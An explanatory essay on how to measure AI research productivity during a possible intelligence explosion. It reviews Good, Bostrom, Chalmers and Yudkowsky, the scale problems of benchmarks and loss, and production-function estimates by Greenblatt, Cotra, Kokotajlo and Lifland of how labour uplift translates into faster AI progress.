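# AI Research Productivity as the Measure of Capability in an Intelligence Explosion

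## What is AI research productivity, and what is an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating progress in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems do so faster. AI research productivity is the rate at which researchers turn their time and computing power into better AI. Researchers now use AI in their work, and if a better model makes them more productive, they can build the next one sooner. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much more productive each new model makes them.

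The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic description of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people could, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought the first such machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess how its successors would work.

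Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a more gradual route. AI takes over a growing share of research until the whole process runs without people, and capabilities then expand rapidly if no bottleneck persists. The workshop participants broadly agreed that this could happen but disagreed widely about how likely it is. Some observers think the current use of AI inside AI companies looks like the early stage of Good's loop. Others compare it to the replacement of machine code by modern programming languages, which made programmers much more productive but did not cause an intelligence explosion.

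### Bostrom's formula

Good did not say how fast the explosion would go. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, put the question of speed into one fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, and it is high when a great deal of skilled work produces a small gain. The effort can come from the system itself, the project building it, or the rest of the world. Bostrom calls the point where the system's own contribution exceeds the other two combined the "crossover". Past that point, each gain in intelligence adds substantially to the effort behind the next gain.

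How fast intelligence grows depends on how recalcitrance changes, as two of Bostrom's examples show. In the simpler one, recalcitrance stays constant and the system applies all its intelligence to improving itself, without outside help. Then dI/dt = I/k, where I is intelligence and k is a constant, so intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. In the other example, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Before the crossover, outside effort alone doubles the system's capability every 18 months. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Bostrom offers both examples as illustrations, and notes that physical limits would slow growth in the second before capability became infinite.

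Bostrom does not say what the I in these equations measures. He calls the formula "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify intelligence, design effort and recalcitrance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* defends the omission, arguing that the case for a fast explosion does not require intelligence to be a single well-defined number, and that the equations are a toy model for setting out possibilities. That is a fair defence of the argument, but it doesn't help anyone check whether an explosion has begun, because without a unit, neither "twice as intelligent" nor a doubling time has an agreed meaning.

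A reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, gives an example that points towards something easier to measure. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, its own staff benefit too, but they perhaps use it for only a couple of minutes a day, or 0.5% of their working hours. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives faster by a factor of only 1.0005, and the feedback loop hardly matters. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and so on, a 10% gain across all of them might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and the feedback would become noticeable. The strength of the loop depends on how much of the developer's own work the product speeds up.

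### How a company makes a frontier model

For AI, that work follows a fairly regular pattern. A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) begins as a neural network with random settings. In pretraining, the company feeds it an enormous amount of text. The network predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and the training program adjusts the settings to make the correct token more likely. Loss measures how badly the network predicts. If the network gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the pretraining loss is the average over text the network has not seen. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

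Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned high grades more frequent. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can easily check whether an answer is correct, as the research group Epoch AI points out. The company measures the model's ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare models.

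Before a company commits to a long and expensive final training run, its researchers run experiments to find out what is worth including in it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of a detailed scenario of how AI might develop called *AI 2027*, sketches a typical month of this work. Most of the computing power goes to the big training run already under way, and several teams share the rest, which is the experiment compute. Each team does about one small training run a week, and in between its members do miniature runs to test and debug their code. The better ideas from the miniature runs are tried at small scale, the most promising of those are tried at a larger scale, and some are eventually used in the big run. The chips are seldom idle because one team's experiments run while another team writes code.

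Toner and colleagues divide the people who do this work into research scientists and research engineers, though the two jobs overlap. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve the scarce compute. Engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs for crashes, and look for bugs and efficiency gains. They also collect and prepare data for pretraining and build the simulated environments used to train models with reinforcement learning.

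The company can get a better model by using more compute in the final training run, or by finding algorithms, data and training methods that get more capability from the same compute, which is called software progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company triples its training compute and finds methods that need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

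### Four measures of productivity

Someone who reports that AI has made a laboratory "five times more productive" may mean any of four quantities, and the number usually gets smaller from each quantity to the next. The last column of the table uses the example of an imaginary laboratory in which AI makes coding five times faster and helps with nothing else.

| Quantity | What it measures | Imaginary laboratory |
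|---|---|---|
| Speed on one task | How much faster a worker finishes a given kind of task with AI | 5 |
| Labour uplift | The factor by which AI multiplies a research worker's useful output, at a fixed supply of experiment compute | about 2.2 |
| Software multiplier | How much faster software progress goes than in the same organisation without AI help | about 1.6 |
| Overall multiplier | How much faster total AI progress goes, from software and from growth in training compute together | about 1.4 |

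The first drop occurs because coding is only part of the job. If the laboratory's researchers used to spend half their hours coding, a researcher who kept to the old mix of tasks would now finish ten hours' work in six, an uplift of about 1.7. But faster coding also makes it worthwhile to write more code, such as extra checks or tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Under a standard economic model that Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, applies to this question, the uplift is about 2.2.

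The more productive researchers still have to share the same computers, which limits how much faster their research goes. The size of this effect is a matter of judgement. The table uses a guess from *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. This guess lowers the figure to 1.6, and other values that Redwood Research considers somewhat plausible would put it anywhere from 1.3 to 1.8. The final drop reflects Redwood Research's estimate that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, and faster coding does not make those runs larger. The laboratory's models therefore improve perhaps 40% faster when its programmers work five times as fast.

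Kokotajlo and Lifland define their "AI R&D progress multiplier" as the number of weeks a company would need without AI help to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with it. They assume no significant growth in compute in either case, so this is a software multiplier. They guess that an AI able to do all of a company's coding would speed up coding about 100 times but software progress only about 5 times, since people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and choose what to try next. Even the fivefold estimate may be too high. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the earlier forecast, puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later, in large part because the project expects less speedup from AI before that point.

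Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research measures acceleration one level lower, at labour. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* counts AI as a Y-times acceleration if it helps the company make more powerful AI as much as having its employees run Y times faster would, if those employees had only the AI systems publicly available in January 2023. At a multiplier of 4, the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having its employees do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Greenblatt prefers this level for discussing how capable a model is, because measures at the higher levels also depend on how much compute the company owns.

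This is a different question from how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The answer to that question tends to overstate how much AI helps, since some of that work was probably worth doing only because it took little time with AI.

Any such definition needs an imaginary company without AI, and it is hard to say which uses of AI that company may keep. A commenter on Greenblatt's post observed that developers train reasoning models partly with data that other AI systems generate or grade. If the company could not do this, the training method might fail altogether, and fairly weak models would already count as a huge acceleration. Greenblatt replied that the definition covers only work that employees do or typically would do, and conceded that this makes it less precise. The commenter then raised the opposite worry, that an AI might be mediocre at human research work but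 so good at mass-producing training environments that it started an intelligence explosion while its measured acceleration was still below 2. The commenter thought this unlikely in the near term, but it is not far-fetched. At the Georgetown workshop, an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than one person could have built. Kokotajlo and Lifland let their company without AI use AI in a "static role", such as generating synthetic data, but not to improve the training process or to choose and carry out experiments.

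### Faster workers and more workers

Greenblatt measures productivity in terms of employees who work faster, and measuring it in extra employees would give a different number. If a discovery takes ten steps of a day's work each, and each step depends on the result of the one before, a researcher who works ten times faster finishes in a day, while ten ordinary researchers still need ten days because only one can work at a time. If the steps were independent, both the fast researcher and the group would finish in a day. Research mixes both kinds of work, so the fast researcher finishes sooner. Ten people also have to keep one another informed, and they sometimes duplicate one another's work. Economists call this a "stepping on toes" effect, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes it among the factors that determine whether AI progress speeds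 up or slows down once AI does the research.

Ten people have one advantage over a single mind, however quick, because they differ and can catch each other's blind spots. A company may lose this advantage with AI workers, since a thousand copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots.

Making researchers faster has limits too. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a company whose whole staff works 30 times faster with the same computers. They estimate that software progress would go only about 7 times faster, because each hour of thought would have a thirtieth as much compute behind it. This is a compute bottleneck, which means there is more research labour than the experiment compute can serve. If the company also had 30 times as many workers, they guess that progress would speed up by a further factor of 3, with a range from 1.5 to 6. The extra workers would watch experiments and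 stop the unpromising ones early, put more thought into each design, and pursue lines of research that need little compute. The two figures don't cleanly compare faster workers with more workers, because the extra workers join a company that is already short of compute. Both figures are also uncertain. The 7 comes from informal polls of researchers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted by judgement, and the 3 comes from their own brainstorming about what extra workers could usefully do.

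A company can add AI labour by running a model faster or by running more copies of it, so a count of AI agents is a poor guide to labour uplift. Kokotajlo and Lifland's "superhuman AI researcher" matches the best human researcher and works 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies as there are human staff. That is nominally at least 900 times the labour, but they estimate a software multiplier of 25.

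## Why measure research speedup and not loss or benchmark scores?

Charts of AI progress usually plot a loss, a benchmark score or a capability index (which combines results on many benchmarks into one number) over time, and people judge whether progress is speeding up by how the curve bends. But the bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis, and nobody has found the right scale for AI capability. The dates on which companies finish new models don't depend on that scale. In an intelligence explosion, AI would bring those dates forward, which is why it makes sense to measure how much current models speed up research.

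### From better machines to faster progress

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke Good's argument into premises and found that it rests most heavily on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine somewhat more intelligent than its makers can build a successor that is better by a similar margin, and repeating this eventually produces superintelligence. Chalmers accepts that the thesis might fail, for example if a 10% gain led to only a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. But he finds it plausible because small differences in design ability among people seem to make large differences to what they design, as with Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

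In a critique condensed in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is brief support for so strong a premise. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, and Thorstad argues that intelligence grew much more slowly. This is hard to dispute on any everyday idea of intelligence, but a claim about how much intelligence grew needs a scale of intelligence, just as Chalmers's thesis does.

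Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Suppose every machine can build a successor with twice its own intelligence. A machine at 4 builds one at 8, and a machine at 16 builds one at 32. The second machine is four times as intelligent as the first, and so is its successor compared with the first machine's successor, so the successors improve in proportion to their builders, as the argument requires. Now score the same machines by the base-2 logarithm. The two builders score 2 and 4, and their successors score 3 and 5. Doubling the builder's score now multiplies the successor's score by only 1.67, so the proportionality fails even though the machines haven't changed. Chalmers responds by admitting only measures that agree reasonably well with intuition, but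 this still leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

Chalmers's chain of generations would also work if each machine took a century to build the next. To conclude that superintelligence would follow soon, he needs a separate premise, that the machines would run on much faster hardware than the human brain.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats an intelligence explosion as an investment problem. Its "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are the further improvements an AI gets by using its better thinking to develop better algorithms, build faster chips or acquire more computing power. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to k new ones, and the reaction grew if k was above 1. With k at 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was slow because the reaction could not sustain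 itself without the few neutrons that came late, from the decay of fission products. If prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had alone given the same k, the return on each cycle would have been the same, but the shorter cycles would have doubled the level every tenth of a second, about a thousand times faster. In AI development, the corresponding delay is the time researchers need to turn one model into a better one.

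Yudkowsky makes the point about time most directly when discussing Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a given area of chip. Yudkowsky once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why a chart of future computing power followed the same trend even after computers had far outgrown the human brain. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky objected that if human engineers double computing speed every 18 months, the doubling time depends on how fast they think, so engineers who think faster should need less time. If the engineers were themselves programs running on the newest chips, a naive calculation would give 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third, with the infinite series finished in 36 months. Yudkowsky does not believe those figures, since the work may get harder and physical limits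 would intervene. Yudkowsky claims only that faster researchers should beat a trend set by researchers of constant speed. Trends in loss and benchmark scores also come from research teams that worked at a certain pace, so faster researchers should beat those trends too.

### What a change of scale leaves alone

A little calculus separates the comparisons that depend on the scale from those that don't. Let x be capability on any scale, and let y = f(x) be a relabelling of it, where f is smooth and increasing so that better models still get higher numbers. By the chain rule,

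dy/dt = f′(x) · dx/dt

Suppose a company's models have reached level x, and it progresses at rate v₁ with AI help but would progress at rate v₀ without it. On the new scale, these rates become f′(x)·v₁ and f′(x)·v₀. The factor f′(x) cancels, so the ratio is v₁/v₀ on both scales.

A comparison of two years does not work out so neatly. If the company is at level a in the first year and level b in the second, with rates v_a and v_b, the ratio on the new scale is

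[f′(b) / f′(a)] × [v_b / v_a]

The first factor equals 1 for every pair of levels only if f is a straight line. For any other relabelling, the apparent acceleration depends on the choice of scale.

A hypothetical company's models are at 100 points in one year. They are improving by 20 points a year with AI help and would improve by 10 without it. Two years later, they are at 200 points, and the rates are 30 with AI help and 10 without. The table shows this history on three scales.

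| Scale | Speedup from AI, first year | Speedup from AI, later year | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| x² | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| ln x | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |

If x is a capability score, progress appears to triple in pace when an analyst plots x² and to slow by a quarter when the analyst plots log x. The figures for the speedup from AI are the same either way. Relabeling each level of capability with the date models first reached it turns any curve that keeps rising into a straight line.

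Relabelling the capability scale from x to f(x) doesn't change the dates at which models arrive. The time between two models is the integral of dx divided by dx/dt, and relabelling multiplies both dx and dx/dt by f′(x), which cancels. If AI help multiplies the pace of research by a constant m throughout the work on a new model, that work takes T₀/m, where T₀ is the time it would have taken without AI.

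### Three models and the date of a fourth

The next example is also invented. A company has released models A, B and C and is working on D. Its training compute stays fixed, so all progress comes from software. Without AI help, its researchers would need 12 months to develop each new model.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| Benchmark score | 70% | 90% | 96% |
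| Software multiplier while researchers use this model | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Months until the next model | 10 | 8 | 6 |

The first two rows show progress slowing. Between models A and B, loss fell by 0.010 a month and the benchmark score rose by 2 points a month. Between B and C, loss fell by about 0.006 a month and the score rose by 0.75 points a month. A reader with only these rows would expect little from model D and could not work out when it would arrive. The third row shows that researchers working with model C need half the usual 12 months, so model D arrives after 6 months.

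The trends in the first two rows also depend on how the numbers are expressed. As correct answers per wrong answer, the benchmark scores are 2.3, 9 and 24, so progress appears to accelerate. If 1.80 of the loss comes from randomness in text that no model could predict, the avoidable part is 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. It halves with each model, which looks like steady progress. All of these versions are correct, but none helps determine the date.

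Predicting when a model will arrive requires both the multiplier and the time the work would take without AI. That time was 12 months here, but later models may need more work. If model D would take 18 months without AI, it arrives after 9 months with AI's help. That is longer than the 8 months for model C, even though AI now speeds up the work more. D would arrive as quickly as C only if the unaided work took at most 16 months. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether the multiplier can keep growing faster than the difficulty of the work.

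Extrapolating the intervals from 10 and 8 to 6 would work here without the multiplier, but we couldn't tell from the intervals whether AI was the cause. They would have shrunk in the same way if the company had hired more researchers.

### No good y-axis

AI capability has no natural scale, as temperature does. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, reviews the available measures and finds none adequate. To say that progress is exponential, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, we need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Existing tests may measure a skill unevenly, and the skill may be only loosely related to what people care about. Running speed, for example, has consistent units, but doubling a footballer's speed does not make them twice as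 good at football.

Benchmark scores also have clear units, but those units don't directly measure capability. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but the scores don't show that the pupil is 50% better. The value of a percentage point also depends on the task. An autopilot may be useful only if it almost never fails, while a system that made scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even if it rarely succeeded.

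A capability index inherits the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index models the score of a model on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a percentage. With α set to 1, a model that scores 50% is one unit above a model that scores 27%, and a model that scores 88% is three units above it. Lewis points out that these distances come from the assumed S-curve. A curve with a different shape, a straight line cut off at both ends, fits the benchmark data about equally well, with an R² of 0.87 against 0.86, and would space the models differently. People also keep designing new benchmarks to tell the newest models apart. If the new tests favour the skills in which those models are strongest, the index may bend upwards for that reason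 alone.

Lewis compares pretraining loss to human reaction time, which also has precise units and correlates with intelligence, but we don't assume that a person who reacts twice as fast is twice as intelligent. Time horizons look more promising. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human workers, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Minutes have a true zero and equal units. But Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, so if capability were proportional to time horizon, one small version update would have added more capability than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with the difficulty of a task, in which case steady gains in ability would appear as exponential growth in minutes.

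The size of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 depends heavily on the measure. It was about twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on an early version of Epoch AI's index and about 30 times as large on time horizons, yet many users felt it was smaller.

Lewis does not rule out that a theory will one day do for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature, and meanwhile regards economic indicators as perhaps the least bad summary. Lewis also grants that a model with a higher score is usually the better one, and measuring the multiplier requires little more than ranking models. To find out how much time AI saves, one has to judge when researchers with AI and researchers without it would reach equally good models, but not how much better those models are than the last ones.

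Benchmarks can help with that judgement, but they don't measure how long the research took or would have taken without AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and concludes that finding out requires direct evidence from within AI companies.

### The case for a logarithmic scale

Some people think intelligence does have a natural scale, the logarithm of effective compute. A model's chance of completing a task, plotted against this logarithm, usually follows a symmetrical S-curve of roughly the same width across tasks. If it were plotted against effective compute itself, the curves would be lopsided and would get wider as compute increased. Many modern intelligence tests assume similar S-curves for people, so the logarithm seems to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. If this is the right scale,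 exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear growth in intelligence, and an intelligence explosion would be much less dramatic than its name suggests.

The same idea lies behind what Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle". If an amount of work w improves an AI only in proportion to log(w), reinvesting the gain adds very little, and the process soon stalls. Chess seems to show such logarithmic returns because Elo ratings are themselves a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps multiply a player's odds of winning by equal factors. Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only a linear increase in Elo, but if each doubling adds 60 points, quadrupling computing power roughly doubles the odds. The odds then grow roughly as the square root of computing power, which is much faster than logarithmic growth, though returns still diminish. Inputs other than computing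 power matter too. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue on a fifth of the computing power.

The tidy S-curves are weaker evidence than they look, because people choose the tasks. Designers mix easy and hard questions so that a benchmark stays useful for a reasonable time, and few publish one that models have already mastered. Lewis doubts that effective compute solves the problem of measuring capability. It can show that one training method is ten times as efficient as another, but a model with ten times the effective compute is not necessarily ten times as capable.

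The speedup from AI stays the same even if the logarithm is the right scale, because the logarithm is just one more choice of f. If effective compute would triple in a year without AI, a multiplier of 2 means that it grows ninefold, which is twice as far on the logarithmic scale, and work that would take a year without AI still takes six months. Yudkowsky makes the broader point that a choice of definition cannot change what a machine does. One proposed definition counts self-improvement only as an increase in a program's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description that would reproduce it. By this definition, an isolated program can improve no faster than the logarithm of time, but it could still invent powerful technologies.

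An agreed natural scale would also make year-to-year comparisons meaningful, which are much easier than comparing against an imaginary company that has no AI.

### What counts as the same progress?

Measuring research speedup doesn't quite remove the need for a scale of progress. If AI doubles the pace of research, the same progress takes half the time, but "the same progress" still has to be defined. It is usually defined by time. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 people with strong forecasting records, a threefold acceleration meant that every year would bring the equivalent of the past three years of improvement, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. This is easy to picture, but someone still has to judge whether a stretch of progress beyond GPT-5 equals a stretch before it, and that comparison needs a scale.

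Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition avoids this because it compares weeks with AI to weeks without it from the same starting point. They also leave out any correction for ideas becoming harder to find, partly because the obvious corrections depend heavily on whether one takes the logarithm of the measure. But nobody can observe the weeks without AI, so the comparison has to be estimated. Progress from year to year can be observed, but comparing one year's progress with another's depends on the scale.

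Even this definition fails when AI systems make discoveries that people could never have made unaided, because the multiplier is then infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this to happen eventually and say they are unsure how to handle it. The problem matters little for present-day models, whose contributions researchers could still match with more time.

A more immediate difficulty is that the derivation treats capability as a single quantity. Suppose a company's models would gain 2 points in coding and 2 in scientific judgement in a year without AI, but 8 in coding and 2 in judgement with it. The multiplier is 4 for coding and 1 for judgement. A plain average gives 2.5, and other weights give anything from 1 to 4. Researchers with AI may never produce models equivalent to those of researchers without it, because the two groups' models improve in different proportions. Kokotajlo and Lifland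 recognise that different AI abilities may lead to different research agendas, but for simplicity they ask forecasters to reduce the differences to one dimension.

Chalmers offers a principled way to weight different abilities. In a version of the intelligence explosion argument that avoids the word "intelligence", Chalmers distinguishes a capacity G, which helps to create systems with more of G, from a capacity H that people care about for other reasons. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. G can explode by itself, but H grows with it only if the two are correlated. Two models therefore matter equally to the feedback loop if they are equally useful for building the next one, however much they differ at medicine or poetry. This makes the research speedup multiplier a sensible measure of how fast the loop is running, though a high multiplier doesn't guarantee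 rapid progress in medicine.

Finally, the speedup depends on a company's staff and compute as well as its model. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing the researchers its AI had made redundant. Its progress with AI would hardly change, but the multiplier compares that with the progress the same company would make without AI, which would be much slower with fewer people. More chips could also raise the multiplier if AI workers make better use of plentiful compute than people do. To keep the multiplier stable, Kokotajlo and Lifland set the comparison company's staff and compute by extending past trends. A company that only wants to know when its next model will be ready can use its own staff and compute, since the date depends on those too. But a company that reports a higher multiplier than another does not necessarily have the better model.

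## If researchers work faster, how much faster does AI improve?

Faster researchers don't bring extra compute, so estimating how much faster AI improves takes two steps. The first is to estimate how much software progress speeds up, given that compute limits the number of experiments. The second is to estimate how much total progress speeds up, given that some of it comes from larger training runs.

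### From labour to software progress

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that takes the quantity of each input and returns the output. The simplest common one is the Cobb-Douglas function. For AI research it reads

software progress ∝ L^a × E^(1−a)

where L is research labour, E is experiment compute and a is a number between 0 and 1. The function assumes that 1% more labour always raises the pace of software progress by about a%, however many researchers already share each chip. Every doubling of labour multiplies the pace by 2^a, so extra labour never becomes useless. Because the exponents add up to 1, a company with ten times the labour and ten times the experiment compute would progress ten times as fast, at least until it had used up the easier ideas.

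The more general function has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

software progress ∝ [a × L^ρ + (1−a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. At σ = 0 the inputs are strict complements, which Kwa compares to left and right shoes, where an extra left shoe is worthless. At high values they are close substitutes, like butter and margarine. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, software progress has a ceiling that it cannot pass without more compute.

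The table shows what a tenfold labour uplift yields when experiment compute stays fixed and a is one half.

| Relation between labour and compute | σ | Software multiplier from 10 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | infinite | 5.5 | none |
| Good substitutes | 2.6 | 4.6 | none |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 3.2 | none |
| Mild complements | 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 |
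| Stronger complements | 0.71 | 2.4 | about 6 |
| Strict complements | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unless σ is close to zero, its exact value makes only a moderate difference at this level of uplift. It matters much more later, when uplift is larger. With a thousand times the labour, Cobb-Douglas gives a multiplier of 32, mild complements give 10 and stronger complements give 5.

At a tenfold uplift, the value of the exponent a matters at least as much. Redwood Research uses 0.55, which turns ten times the labour into 3.5 times the software progress. It also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these would give 2 and 5 times the progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a sevenfold software speedup for a staff working 30 times faster, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.57.

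Company budgets suggest a lower figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company minimises its costs, the exponent on an input equals that input's share of research spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If *a* is one third, a tenfold uplift makes AI improve only 2.2 times as fast. This is probably too pessimistic, because the spending share reflects the gain from hiring more people, and making the same people faster is worth more.

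### From software to overall progress

The second step is simpler. Since effective compute is a product, the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency add. If software normally supplies a share s of the growth, and AI multiplies software progress by m while training compute grows as before, then

overall multiplier = (1 − s) + s × m

With s at two thirds and m at 2.5, the overall multiplier is 2.

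Better methods may help more in larger training runs, whereas the formula assumes they help equally at every size. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that pretraining methods improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. If so, some software progress depends on training runs getting larger. In their extreme example, a new algorithm adds nothing until the company has enough training compute to exploit it, so a burst of research would soon produce algorithms that the company lacks the compute to use. They also offer a more hopeful explanation, that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because compute was growing, and might have found other methods if compute had not grown.

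### Greenblatt's forward estimate

Greenblatt worked through both steps in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, starting from a threefold labour uplift. If compute were no obstacle, software progress would also go three times as fast, a gain of 2 over the normal pace of 1. Greenblatt takes 25% off the gain for the compute bottleneck, which leaves 1.5 and makes the software multiplier 2.5. Software accounts for two fifths of AI progress in this estimate, so

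overall multiplier = 2/5 × 2.5 + 3/5 = 1.6

With no penalty the answer would be 1.8, and with a 50% penalty it would be 1.4.

For a tenfold uplift, Greenblatt estimates an overall multiplier of 3.2, with a range from 2.8 to 4.6 for the same two alternatives. This requires a software multiplier of 6.5, which implies a penalty of about 39%. The penalty is larger than before because Greenblatt expects each further doubling of labour to lose more to the bottleneck.

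Greenblatt also mentions the square root of the labour uplift as a reasonable starting guess for the software multiplier. This is Cobb-Douglas with a = 0.5, and it gives much lower overall multipliers, 1.3 for a threefold uplift and 1.9 for a tenfold one.

In April 2026 Greenblatt called the earlier modelling out of date. The newer version uses an exponent of 0.55 and attributes two thirds of progress to software. A threefold uplift still makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, because the larger share for software offsets the stronger bottleneck, but a tenfold uplift now makes it 2.7 times as fast.

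### Cotra's backward estimate

Ajeya Cotra of METR works in the opposite direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI caused the speedup.

Doubling the overall pace requires a software multiplier of 1 + 1/s, according to the formula for the overall multiplier, where s is the share of progress that software normally supplies. This is 3 if the share is half and 2.5 if it is two thirds. Cotra arrives at about the same range, then widens it to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which makes the software multiplier the square root of the labour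 uplift. The labour uplift must therefore be between 4 and 9.

This range describes the start of the faster period. A company that makes software progress faster also uses up its easier ideas faster. Its human staff still grows at roughly the old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the uplift would need to be about 10, and stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

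The uplift needed to sustain a faster pace can grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's staff doubles and its experiment compute triples every year, just enough to keep software progress steady without AI. Then AI raises the pace to 2.5 times the old one, which at first takes an uplift of about 6. After three months, the company has used up 7.5 months' worth of ideas at the old pace, but its staff and compute have grown for only three months. The uplift has to reach about 12 to make up for the missing growth. After six months, it has to reach about 24. The required uplift depends heavily on how long AI has been responsible for the faster pace, so Cotra's figure of 10 is very rough.

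### Why the estimates differ

Greenblatt originally estimated that if researchers did everything ten times faster, overall AI progress would be 3.2 times as fast. Cotra thinks it would take the same tenfold uplift to double the rate of progress.

Most of the gap between Greenblatt's and Cotra's estimates comes from the compute bottleneck. For a tenfold uplift, Greenblatt's penalty leaves a software multiplier of 6.5, while Cotra's square root leaves 3.2. Cotra gives software a larger share of progress, which narrows the gap, so Cotra's overall multiplier would at first be 2.1 to 2.4. The rest of the gap arises because Greenblatt calculates the speedup at one moment, before faster research has used up ideas and made further research harder.

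The comparison is clearer if every estimate answers the same question, namely how much labour uplift it takes to double the overall pace.

| Estimate | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 |
| Greenblatt's original formula, with a 25% penalty | 4.3 |
| Redwood Research, April 2026 | 5.3 |
| Cotra, at the start | 4 to 9 |
| AI Futures Project | about 8 |
| Cotra, after several months | about 10 |
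| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 |

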